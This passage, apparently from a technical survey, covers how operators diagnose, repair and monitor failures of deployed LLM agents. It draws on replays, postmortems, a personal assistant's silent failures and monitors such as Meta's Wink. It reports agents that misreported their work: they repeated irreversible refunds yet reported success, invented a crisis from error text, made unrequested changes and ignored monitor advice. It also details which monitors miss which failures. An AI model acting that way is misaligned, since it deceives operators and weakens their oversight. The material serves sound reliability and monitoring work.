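The unchanged replays show that the late confirmation is enough to cause the failure, even without an overloaded provider. The model affects how often the failure happens, but only the changes to the timing and the tool stop it completely. Repairing the tool is better than extending the time limit, because the failure would return whenever a confirmation took longer than the new limit. A harness that checks for the first payment before allowing a retry, like the one in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, would also stop these 27 double refunds, but it could miss a payment that was still on its way.

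The number of replays needed depends on how precisely staff have defined the trigger. If they replayed ordinary timeouts, 6.75% of which lead to a double refund, they would need 43 replays without a failure to keep the risk of a lucky pass below 5%. They would need only two if they used runs that fail 90% of the time.

A change that saves a run does not always reveal the original bug. Canale and Soulis give full credit for any action that rescues the run, even if the first mistake came earlier. In their tests, changes suggested by Grok 4.7, the best-scoring model, raised the success rate by an average of 51 points. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a single action that helped.

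Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states at 20%. The differences all disappeared once the saved states included the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. The missing information never changed the final result of a task, and the test used no language model, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Operators should still compare unchanged replays with the original run, because replays can match each other but differ from the original.

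### When two things have to go wrong

Some failures need two mistakes. For example, a customer is refunded twice when the agent repeats a refund request and the tool accepts the repeat. Fixing either mistake in a replay prevents the second refund, so replays that change one at a time can make each mistake look fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors.

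Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. If the agent redoes both steps, the run fails 9% of the time. If it keeps one mistake and redoes the other step, the run fails 30% of the time, and if it keeps both mistakes, the run always fails. Keeping the first mistake adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate when the agent redoes the second step (30 − 9) and 70 points when it keeps the second mistake (100 − 30). The average is 45.5 points, and it is the same for the second mistake.

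Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points in a simulated case with these rates. It has not yet been tested in the same way on real failures, where nobody knows the correct shares in advance. One repair may also be more useful than the other even when the shares are equal. Repairing the payment tool protects the shop whichever model it uses later, whereas a prompt that discourages retries may stop working when the model changes.

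### Testing the explanation on new tasks

Replays test whether a change would have prevented a particular failure, but they don't show whether the agent makes the same mistake on other tasks. ProbeAgent, which groups failures by cause, also tests for such repeated mistakes. For each failure, a language model proposes what the agent did wrong and what triggered it. The software then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change other details, such as the subject, the data or the output format.

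For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the required report, the new task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. Before using a task, ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. The model that built the task also reviews it, in a separate session, for shortcuts and missing instructions. The agent that made the original error then attempts each new task up to three times, and a language model judges whether the error recurs. A task counts if the error recurs in any attempt.

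Huang and colleagues set these standards and tested 119 explanations:

| Result on the new tasks | Label | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least three tasks; error recurs in two thirds or more | Agent behaviour | 20 (17%) |
| At least three tasks; error recurs in some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 (22%) |
| At least three tasks; error never recurs | Task-specific | 48 (40%) |
| Fewer than three tasks | Unverified | 25 (21%) |

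Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough tests met the standard for agent behaviour, and about half of the 94 errors never recurred. A convincing explanation of one failure is therefore a poor basis for predicting the next. Another 120 proposed explanations did not reach this test within the search budget, so these proportions may not apply to all failures.

The thresholds suit errors that occur often when their trigger is present. The table shows the likely labels for three tasks with three attempts each, assuming that attempts are independent and the judge is always right.

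| Chance of the error in each attempt | Task-specific | Weak | Agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 6.75% | 53% | 37% | 9% |
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The test would probably miss the pattern if the shop used "timeout" as the trigger, which has a 6.75% failure rate. It would almost certainly detect the pattern if every new task included a timeout after a successful payment.

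The new tasks must also keep the part of the software that contains the bug. If they used an ordering tool that recognises repeated requests, the double payment would never recur, and ProbeAgent would classify the error as task-specific even though the payment tool was still faulty. The opposite mistake is also possible because the test has no matching tasks without the trigger. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts under all conditions would usually count as agent behaviour, even if the suspected trigger had no effect on it. An operator can correct this by building each new task in two versions, with and without the trigger.

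A fault classed as "agent behaviour" may be in the model or the harness. The test keeps both the same, so the operator has to change one of them to find out which is responsible.

In Huang and colleagues' own data, seven groups of apparently similar failures had more than one recurrence test, and in four of those groups the tests produced different labels. The grouping may have been wrong, or the tests may have been too small to give a stable answer. A manual check of 20 test environments also found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, so an agent may fail several such tasks without having done anything wrong.

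### Three bugs behind one complaint

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how engineers traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from 4 September |
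| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change reversed from 4 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. Even if they had, they would still have needed to find the older bug that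 the change had made more visible.

The compiler bug shows how a workaround can hide a second cause. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the model was supposed to choose it every time, and they added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to calculations with different levels of numerical precision, corrected them and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That bug appeared only with certain settings, and its behaviour changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

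Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each of the three bugs affected a different mix of models and hardware, so together the reports looked like one random decline. Splitting the complaints by model and hardware might have separated the causes sooner.

A similar mix-up occurred in Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about a general decline to a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to write less. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from most internal tests, and engineers took more than a week to find it. They found the problem with the prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt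 and measuring the effect of each. They removed the instruction after one test showed that it lowered performance by 3%.

Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports on complaints that the performance of its coding agent, Codex, had declined. The investigation found several small problems, including older hardware that performed slightly worse, summaries that lost information in long conversations, and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. It concluded that no single large issue explained the decline. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer's account, says that the developer reported the root cause of another Codex bug in January 2026, and that the bug had been present since a release on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's investigation had not identified this bug, and it is unclear how much of the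 earlier decline the bug explains.

### When one failure is enough

Operators should investigate a single failure fully if a repeat could cause serious or irreversible harm. A $40 overpayment does not justify days of work, but the same defect would in a tool that transfers $40,000. Operators should also investigate fully if the agent did something its permissions should have prevented, such as deleting a live database, even if a backup limited the damage.

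One failure leaves the true rate very uncertain. If it is the only one in 10,000 runs, the 95% interval extends up to about one in 1,800. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 runs a day could expect another roughly every day. The estimate is also valid only if someone would have noticed any earlier failures. In Li's tests, agents that duplicated an action usually reported success, and in 80% of those runs they listed nothing as uncertain.

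Operators cannot rely on agents to be more careful when the stakes are higher. After an unclear error, Li's agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the agents showed no sign of extra caution.

Before looking for the cause of a severe failure, the operator should save the trace and the state of every tool, and restrict the agent's access. The investigation should establish why the agent attempted the action and why the harness or tool allowed it. Replays can help, but even after 20 replays without a repeat, the chance of the failure from the replayed point could still be as high as 14%.

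### Choosing the next test

These are starting points, and an operator may find more than one situation in the same set of failures.

| Evidence seen | Likely situation | Next test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs almost every time under a narrow trigger, with several models | Defect in the surrounding software | Change only the suspected tool or harness part, then replay | Repair that part and check similar tools |
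| The failure is common under one condition with one model but rare with another | Model tendency | Build new tasks with and without the condition; try another model in the same harness | Remove the condition, add a check to the harness or change the model |
| Failures occur under many conditions, and unchanged replays often succeed | Diffuse base rate | Split the failures by other conditions; use control limits to look for changes | Redesign the process, for example by adding an independent check |
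| The symptom is the same, but triggers, start dates or versions differ, or a repair stops only some failures | Several bugs | Set aside the explained failures and compare the rest again | Repair each bug separately and keep the class open until all are fixed |
| Someone found the trigger by searching through many conditions | Not yet known | Write the trigger down and test it on later runs, then replay | Use a workaround until the tests identify a cause |
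| One failure caused, or nearly caused, severe harm | Any of the four | Save all records, restrict access and investigate fully without waiting for a repeat | Block the dangerous action first, then repair whatever allowed it |

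## Does fixing a whole class stop the failure from returning?

A repair can pass its test and the same failure can still return elsewhere or in another form. Few operators of AI agents have published enough of their failure history to show how often this happens. The fullest record comes from Wei Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal assistant and analysed eight weeks of its silent failures in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Hospitals have investigated the causes of serious incidents for much longer, with mixed results.

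### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Wu's assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect material and send reports. By June, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. Claude, working as a coding agent, helped Wu build the assistant and drafted the study.

The study covers the 22 failures from 9 April to 2 June that reached daily use, stayed silent while the automatic checks reported no problem, and ended with a complete written analysis. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Before repairing anything, Wu and Claude had to trace the causes from the first event to what the user saw, and explain why the failure happened then and not earlier.

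Wu first sorted the failures by the job or file in which they occurred, but abandoned this because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Knowing the location of one failure didn't help to predict or prevent the next, whereas a single automatic search for a faulty coding pattern could protect every job at once. Sorting by mechanism produced five classes:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
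|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another program behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app collapsed messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| An error message disappears or loses its meaning | 5 | An alert said only "Bad Gateway" when the real cause was a used-up quota |
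| A model turns an error into a believable falsehood | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that did not exist |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while the Mac blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal |

The five classes fitted the last nine incidents without changes. But Wu and Claude assigned the classes themselves, so nobody knows whether other people would sort the incidents the same way.

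### The invented platform crisis

An overnight job used a model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes. A malformed character cut a request short, and the software that forwards requests to the models returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job wrote errors to the same output as its results, so the next step stored the errors as if they were signals.

In a second request, a model was then asked to find themes in the stored text. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to Wu as a routine report with every test passing.

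Wu made several repairs, including cleaning up malformed characters and telling the model not to treat error messages as news. The most important was a single redirection command that sent diagnostic messages to a separate output, where no later step would read them as data.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever hides it until a person notices. In the invented crisis, the malformed character was the trigger and the mixing of errors with results was the amplifier. The concealer was the lack of any check on whether the stored text was a signal or an error message.

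Removing only the malformed character would have left the system open to the same failure, because a network outage or an expired password could have put a different error message in the same place. Operators can't list every possible trigger in advance, but they can repair the design flaws in their own software. According to Wu, every failure that came back had received a fix only for its trigger.

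In the invented double refund example, the late confirmation is the trigger and the payment tool's acceptance of repeated requests is the amplifier. The agent's report of success and the lack of any comparison between payments and refund cases both hide the failure. Extending the harness's 30-second limit would address only the trigger. With a daily comparison of payments and cases, staff would find a double refund the next day instead of three weeks later, though the comparison would not prevent it.

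### From a point fix to an automatic scanner

Wu describes three stages in preventing a repeat. The first was a point fix, in which Wu repaired one program in the assistant that used a software component without loading it first. Two days later, a tool that edited many scripts at once put the same bug into eight of them. A safeguard kept the scripts running by skipping the part that failed, so nobody saw an error.

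The second stage is a written rule for the whole class, such as "send diagnostic messages to a separate output". The study ended with 23 of these rules, which work only if people and coding agents remember them. In the third stage, a scanner searches all the code for violations every day and whenever someone changes it. Wu had 14 scanners and recorded no failure that recurred after a scanner began checking for violations of its rule.

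Scanners and checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of the assistant's checks ran no code and reported success. Wu discovered this when a new check passed even though Wu had deliberately broken something it should have caught. Every new check now has to catch a planted fault before Wu relies on it.

Midway through the study, Wu and Claude reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the checks could have done:

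| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have fully prevented the incident | 0 |
| Existing checks would have given partial warning | 2 |
| The checks missed a kind of failure that nobody had considered | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would block at least half of the recurrence | 13 |

The zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents, because a failure that an existing check prevented would not have been in the study. The study also left out failures that the tests caught early, which affects the finding that a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures. Wu also suggests that this system may have an unusually attentive owner. The result still shows that a person can notice failures that thousands of tests miss.

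The figure of 13 out of 15 is a prediction by the people who wrote the new checks. They later tested the checks with 16 acts of sabotage, ten of which repeated known incidents. The checks missed some at first, and caught all 16 only after Wu added more checks to cover the misses.

No failures recurred after the third stage, which is encouraging, but the study ended on 11 June, about nine weeks after the first incident, and some scanners had been running for much less time than that. The comparison with point fixes is also uneven. Early recurrences will tend to count against point fixes, because every lesson starts as one and a recurrence is a good reason to write a scanner.

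Wu found that silent failures as a whole kept occurring at a roughly constant rate, but in new forms. The 22 incidents included at least 28 cases. In one case, a program written to retry failed actions caused twenty scripts to stop partway through without warning.

### What turned up after the study

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) mainly describes an automated observer for the same assistant, but a postscript revised in October reports later failures. The most serious had been running for about five months when Wu found it on 28 September, so it was almost certainly present during the original study. Two jobs had been sending text to the assistant's knowledge base in a form the receiving program could not read. On 327 occasions, the program discarded the text, saved a meaningless note and reported success. Wu compares this failure to an earlier incident in which a weekly review presented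 leftover headings as finished work. The checks added after that incident did not detect the new failure.

Another failure shows that a class-wide fix can miss some cases. After a finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it, Wu built software that compares the list of registered jobs with the actual schedule. Wu later discovered that a weekly check for software upgrades had not run for four months. The check existed only in the documentation, which is probably why the comparison missed it.

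In a third case, a nightly report took almost all its citations from a single month. The program always read from one end of an archive, and the first repair switched it to the other end, so one month still dominated the report. All 22 tests for the repair passed because they checked how the program selected text, not which months appeared in the report. The same program cut off an alphabetical list of sources, leaving out four of the 19 it listed as analysed. Wu now requires tests to check what the user will see first, and repairs to cover every place that relies on the same assumption.

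### A second record of repeated failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 failures in a collection of personal documents and scripts that three AI tools edited over six weeks. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases. In eight others, it did not recur for at least a week. The outcome of the remaining 71 was unknown, usually because less than a week had passed.

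Among the 47 cases with a known outcome, 83% recurred. That percentage is probably too high, because a repeat counted immediately, while a fix had to hold for a week to count as a success. The standard for a repeat, an error of "the same kind", is also broad. In 57 of the 118 cases, the original fix was a point fix, meaning that someone corrected the affected document without adding a rule or a check.

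Outdated documentation was the largest class, with 48 failures, and it kept recurring in new forms. A check introduced on 24 September covered files that had to change together. Soon afterwards, documents gave the wrong number of scripts, which led to new checks on 3 October. Outdated references to renamed scripts appeared next, and a fix followed on 9 October. On 14 October, two audits found another 38 outdated statements. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but the class was too broad for any one of them to cover.

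Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed some of the failures with and without their fixes. Without the check on document counts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left outdated numbers in all three runs. With the check, it corrected every number in the two runs it completed. These runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the mechanism was clear, because the check rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the lines to correct. A written rule against overestimating task times made no difference to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with or without it.

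### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals use root-cause analysis to investigate serious incidents and prevent similar ones. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens during cataract surgery. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that staff had not double-checked them properly. The hospital introduced a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, another surgeon at the hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens in a different patient.

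Weak remedies like these are common. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one US hospital over eight years. Among those that proposed solutions, the most common types were training, process changes and reminders of existing policy. In one case, after staff left a sponge inside a patient during an operation, the investigators declared the counting policy "effective as written" and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings.

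Objects left inside patients, medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body all kept happening. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that weak solutions were the reason. But they counted incidents without comparing rates before and after each solution, so the analyses may have prevented some incidents.

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and prefer a guard to a warning. An instruction in an agent's prompt is a warning, and a harness that blocks a second payment is a guard. Making the payment tool recognise repeated requests removes the hazard, at least for requests with the same key.

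A good solution also has to be carried out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of the actions recommended by their own incident analyses. They also warn that a measure against one risk can create another, and that investigations may become a routine that produces little except a report. They suggest, among other changes, analysing many incidents together, which could reveal a badly designed product that no single hospital department would identify as the cause.

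Reviews disagree about whether root-cause analysis makes patients safer. *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García et al., 2020) found 21 relevant studies, only two of which could show any improvement. But some of the 21 examined recommendations or interviewed staff, so they could not have measured an effect on patients.

*Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. All ten reported improvements after hospitals carried out the recommendations. The studies examined past changes and measured success in different ways, and teams may be more likely to publish successes than failures.

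One Veterans Affairs programme addressed a whole class of hazards. Its hospitals used a checklist to find and remove physical dangers in mental health wards, including glass that could shatter. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* gives a rate of 4.2 suicides per 100,000 admissions before the programme. The rate afterwards was 0.74, or 82% lower, according to SPRC's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a summary of the research. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care may have contributed. But the improvement lasted seven years, and VA Research Currents, the department's research magazine, stresses that the changes were built into the wards, so staff did not have to remember them.

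### Fixes that cause new failures

Repairs to AI agents can also move a risk or create a new one. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves an agent's harness, mostly by editing its instructions. When the system added a sixth reminder to a customer-service agent, the agent's compliance fell from 94.7% to 80.7% because the rules conflicted. A safeguard meant to reject changes that broke tasks the agent could already do only checked whether a task went from passing to failing, so it missed the smaller conflicts that had been building up.

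A change that helps with one kind of work can harm another. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) describes a harness adapted for writing software tests, which included an instruction to undo temporary changes to the program once the test worked. That instruction makes sense when the test is the product, but it can ruin a task that asks for a repair. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which measures how agents cope with changes to their harness, the largest losses of earlier ability were 4.0%, 5.3% and 34.7% for three kinds of change.

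Coding agents often break existing features when they change a program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long series of programming requests. Breaking an existing feature was the most common type of first failure for every model, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. An existing test failed in 1,251 of the 1,329 places where an agent broke something, so an operator who runs all the old tests after every repair would find most of this damage, but not damage that no test covers.

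Security repairs can fail by being too broad or too narrow. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) had coding agents repair weaknesses in applications that use language models. In 11.3% to 24.8% of the failed attempts, the agent blocked the attack but broke normal use. In others, the repair was too narrow. One agent made a chat program neutralise dangerous web code in ordinary messages, which stopped three versions of an attack, but messages that were already formatted took a different route through the program and avoided the new protection.

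*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how a narrow repair allowed one bug to keep returning. Meiklejohn's app was supposed to mark concerts as live when they began, but it could not read the format of the dates in its database. For a day, it logged an error every minute and marked no concerts as live. After an emergency repair, Claude wrote a similar feature for ending concerts, copied the original bug into it and removed the repair from the first feature. Another fix changed how both features read dates but left part of the emergency repair in one of them, so concerts again failed to go live.

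Meiklejohn finally added tests that ran both features against a real database. By then the instruction file for Claude had grown to more than 500 lines, many written after earlier failures. This is one developer's experience, but the *HarnessX* result suggests that accumulating instructions has drawbacks. Operators can look for rules they no longer need by replaying old failures with those rules removed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 such replays, half with the fix and half without, in ten minutes for about $3.55.

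### How many clean runs show that a fix worked

An operator who sees no failures after a repair needs to know how much that proves. If each relevant run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

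(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is accurate enough for most purposes once *n* reaches about 30.

| Relevant runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A failure that does not appear in three replays, the number Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran for each condition, could therefore still occur in more than half of runs. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* warns that three runs cannot show that a failure is gone. Wu recorded no recurrences, but if each of the 14 scanners counts as one trial, the upper limit is 19%, so up to about one in five such classes might return over a similar period.

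In the refund example, the shop needs 300 timeouts without a double refund to show that fewer than 1% of timeouts now cause one. Refunds without a timeout don't count, because the bug had no chance to appear. The small shop has only 60 timeouts a year, so this would take five years. After one year without a double refund, it could only say that the rate was probably below 4.9%, barely less than the original one in 20.

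The shop can get an answer much sooner by causing timeouts in a test copy of its systems. The timeouts should affect payments that failed, went through or were still pending, in proportions similar to real use. Repeating a single recorded case 300 times would not be enough. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that turns a recorded failure into a permanent test by running the new code at chosen points and using the recorded results everywhere else. In trials with six failures, the tests detected every unrepaired version and accepted the repairs. But if the model's replies come from the recording, running the test 300 times only repeats one result and doesn't show what a live model would do.

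If a bug occurred 90% of the time, two clean replays make it unlikely that the bug remains unchanged. But they would not rule out a remaining failure rate of 50%, for instance if the harness sometimes failed to attach the key.

If one of the 300 timeouts leads to a double refund, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The shop would then need about 475 timeouts in total, with no further failures, to show a rate below 1%. Staff should first check whether that one failure has the same cause.

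The calculation also assumes that staff would notice every failure. If their check detects only half of all double refunds, 300 timeouts with none detected put the true rate below about 2%, not 1%. A new model, prompt, harness or payment tool can change the failure rate, so earlier clean runs may no longer apply. An operator who changes the harness every week will rarely see 300 real timeouts on one version, and would do better to run the artificial timeouts automatically before each release.

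## What do automated monitors catch in deployed agents?

A period without reported failures is weak evidence that an agent works reliably unless a person or an automatic check would have noticed a failure. People can read only a small share of a busy agent's runs, so operators also use monitors, which check live runs automatically and raise alerts. A monitor has to detect the failure itself, whereas diagnosis after the event starts from a run already known to have failed.

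Evidence from live use is scarce. Meta has published results from a monitor that covers thousands of its developers, and Wu has published results from one personal assistant. Most other figures come from benchmarks and test runs.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

Most services record status codes, response times and error rates. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that passes requests to language models, calls a failure "loud" if it shows up in such records and "silent" if it does not. Its examples of silent failures include dropped parts of a conversation and a cheaper model substituted for the one requested. Developers mostly find and fix loud failures, because their monitoring detects them.

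Measuring quality may not close this gap. *Evaluation Blindness* (Pandey, 2026) examined seven kinds of failure in live agent systems and found that no standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

Monitors built for agents examine the run itself in one of four ways. The last column shows how each method applies to the hypothetical example of a double refund after a late confirmation.

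| Kind of monitor | What it examines | What it would do with the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One known pattern, such as an empty final answer | Flag the second payment request, if somebody had written a rule for it |
| Statistics on the run | How far the run's length, wording or timing differs from normal runs | Perhaps flag the retry, along with many harmless retries |
| Check of claims against tool results | Whether the tool results support what the agent reported | Find nothing, because the tool confirmed one payment of $40 and the agent reported $40 |
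| Second model as judge | The trace or the final message | Perhaps notice the unchecked retry, or accept the confident closing message |

Checking the agent's claims against its tool results fails here because the first confirmation never reached the agent. Only the payment ledger shows that the shop paid $80. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a check that reads such records directly. For each action, the developer writes a condition that is true only if every expected effect is present. For an invoice, the record must exist and have the right number and amount.

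The condition has to be complete. A check that only required a $40 payment would accept the double refund, so the shop would have to require exactly one such payment. Someone has to write these conditions for each task because software cannot work them out from a tool's interface. A check can also report a false failure if it runs before the change appears.

### Wink: correcting coding agents at Meta

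*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a second model to watch Meta's coding agent and advise it during a run. The researchers first read hundreds of runs that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes: specification drift, reasoning problems and tool call failures. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for these problems in about 42,800 live runs over five weeks.

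| Class | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Specification drift | Made changes nobody had requested | 6.6% |
| Reasoning problems | Repeated itself in a loop | 5.2% |
| Tool call failures | Kept calling tools wrongly or ignored their errors | 14.0% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% |

The 29.2% is an estimate. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be right but do not report how many problems it missed. Some of the flagged runs may also have ended well, since an agent can recover from a loop or a bad tool call.

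Runs with Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, ignored instructions less often than runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). The rate of tool call failures was about 11% with both models.

In live use, Wink sends the trace so far to a second model every few steps. If that model detects a problem, it writes advice, which the harness adds to the agent's context. The agent keeps working in the meantime, and the user does not see the advice. In one example, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code directly instead. After Wink added advice to use the tool, the agent did so.

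The agent recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 runs with one intervention and in 79.1% of 5,360 runs with several. This is weak evidence that the advice worked. Another model used the 15 steps after the advice to judge whether the agent had recovered, and nobody compared these runs with similar runs without advice. Some agents had already recovered by the time the advice arrived. The group with one intervention is also biased towards success, because an agent that kept misbehaving would probably have triggered another intervention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, also points out that recovery within 15 steps doesn't show whether the whole task succeeded or whether the problem returned in later runs.

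A second test did have a comparison group, made up of live runs on which Wink detected problems but gave no advice. Wink found a problem in 18.6% of its checks on those runs, and in 15.1% on runs where it also gave advice. The significance test treated the checks as independent, although each run contributed more than five on average, so the evidence is weaker than the very small *p*-value suggests.

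The best evidence comes from a 15-day trial in which Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic:

| Measure | Change with Wink | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens used per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Times an engineer had to step in, per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These gains are far smaller than a 90% recovery rate might suggest, partly because the averages include sessions in which Wink gave no advice. None of the measures shows whether the finished code was correct. The researchers also read a sample of runs that had not recovered and found that the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the advice (37%).

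### Statistical monitoring on test runs

Having a second model read every run is expensive. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a statistical monitor that takes less than a millisecond per step and learns only from healthy runs. The study used 2,823 recorded runs on test tasks, none from an agent serving customers.

At each step, the monitor predicts measurements of the next one, including its wording, the model's uncertainty about its own tokens, the tool used and the time taken. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the step's surprise, *q*ₜ. As in a CUSUM control chart, the monitor adds up surprise that is higher than usual:

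*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*(*q*ₜ) − κ)

Here *z* is the surprise relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from adding up. The monitor keeps separate totals for wording, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when any total passes a limit. Dubey set that limit so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, usually 5%, would exceed it.

Most of the tests used injected faults, and detection varied widely between sets of runs:

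| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| Agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was better at detecting changes in what an agent did than errors in what it read or wrote. On a separate benchmark of unsafe runs, it flagged 51% of the runs where the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

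Dubey then ran an agent 30 times without injecting anything, using a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it added information that its sources did not support. The statistical monitor caught one of the three invented counts, and it tended to rate the failed runs as more normal than the successful ones. Even after recalibration for that setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, and flagging runs at random at that rate would also catch about one invented count in three.

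Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. Dubey planned a larger test and decided in advance that it needed at least ten fabrications. The test's 55 runs produced two, so Dubey makes no claim about how well the monitor detects them. A five-line code check for a missing final answer did better on the other failures, catching all seven silent stops with no false alarms.

### Why injected faults flatter a monitor

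Sudden, obvious faults are the easiest for researchers to inject. Dubey's monitors caught most abrupt changes of goal, but every monitor that checked for surprising steps missed slow drift. The same problem affects failure attribution, where a simple word-counting method did far better on injected errors than on natural ones.

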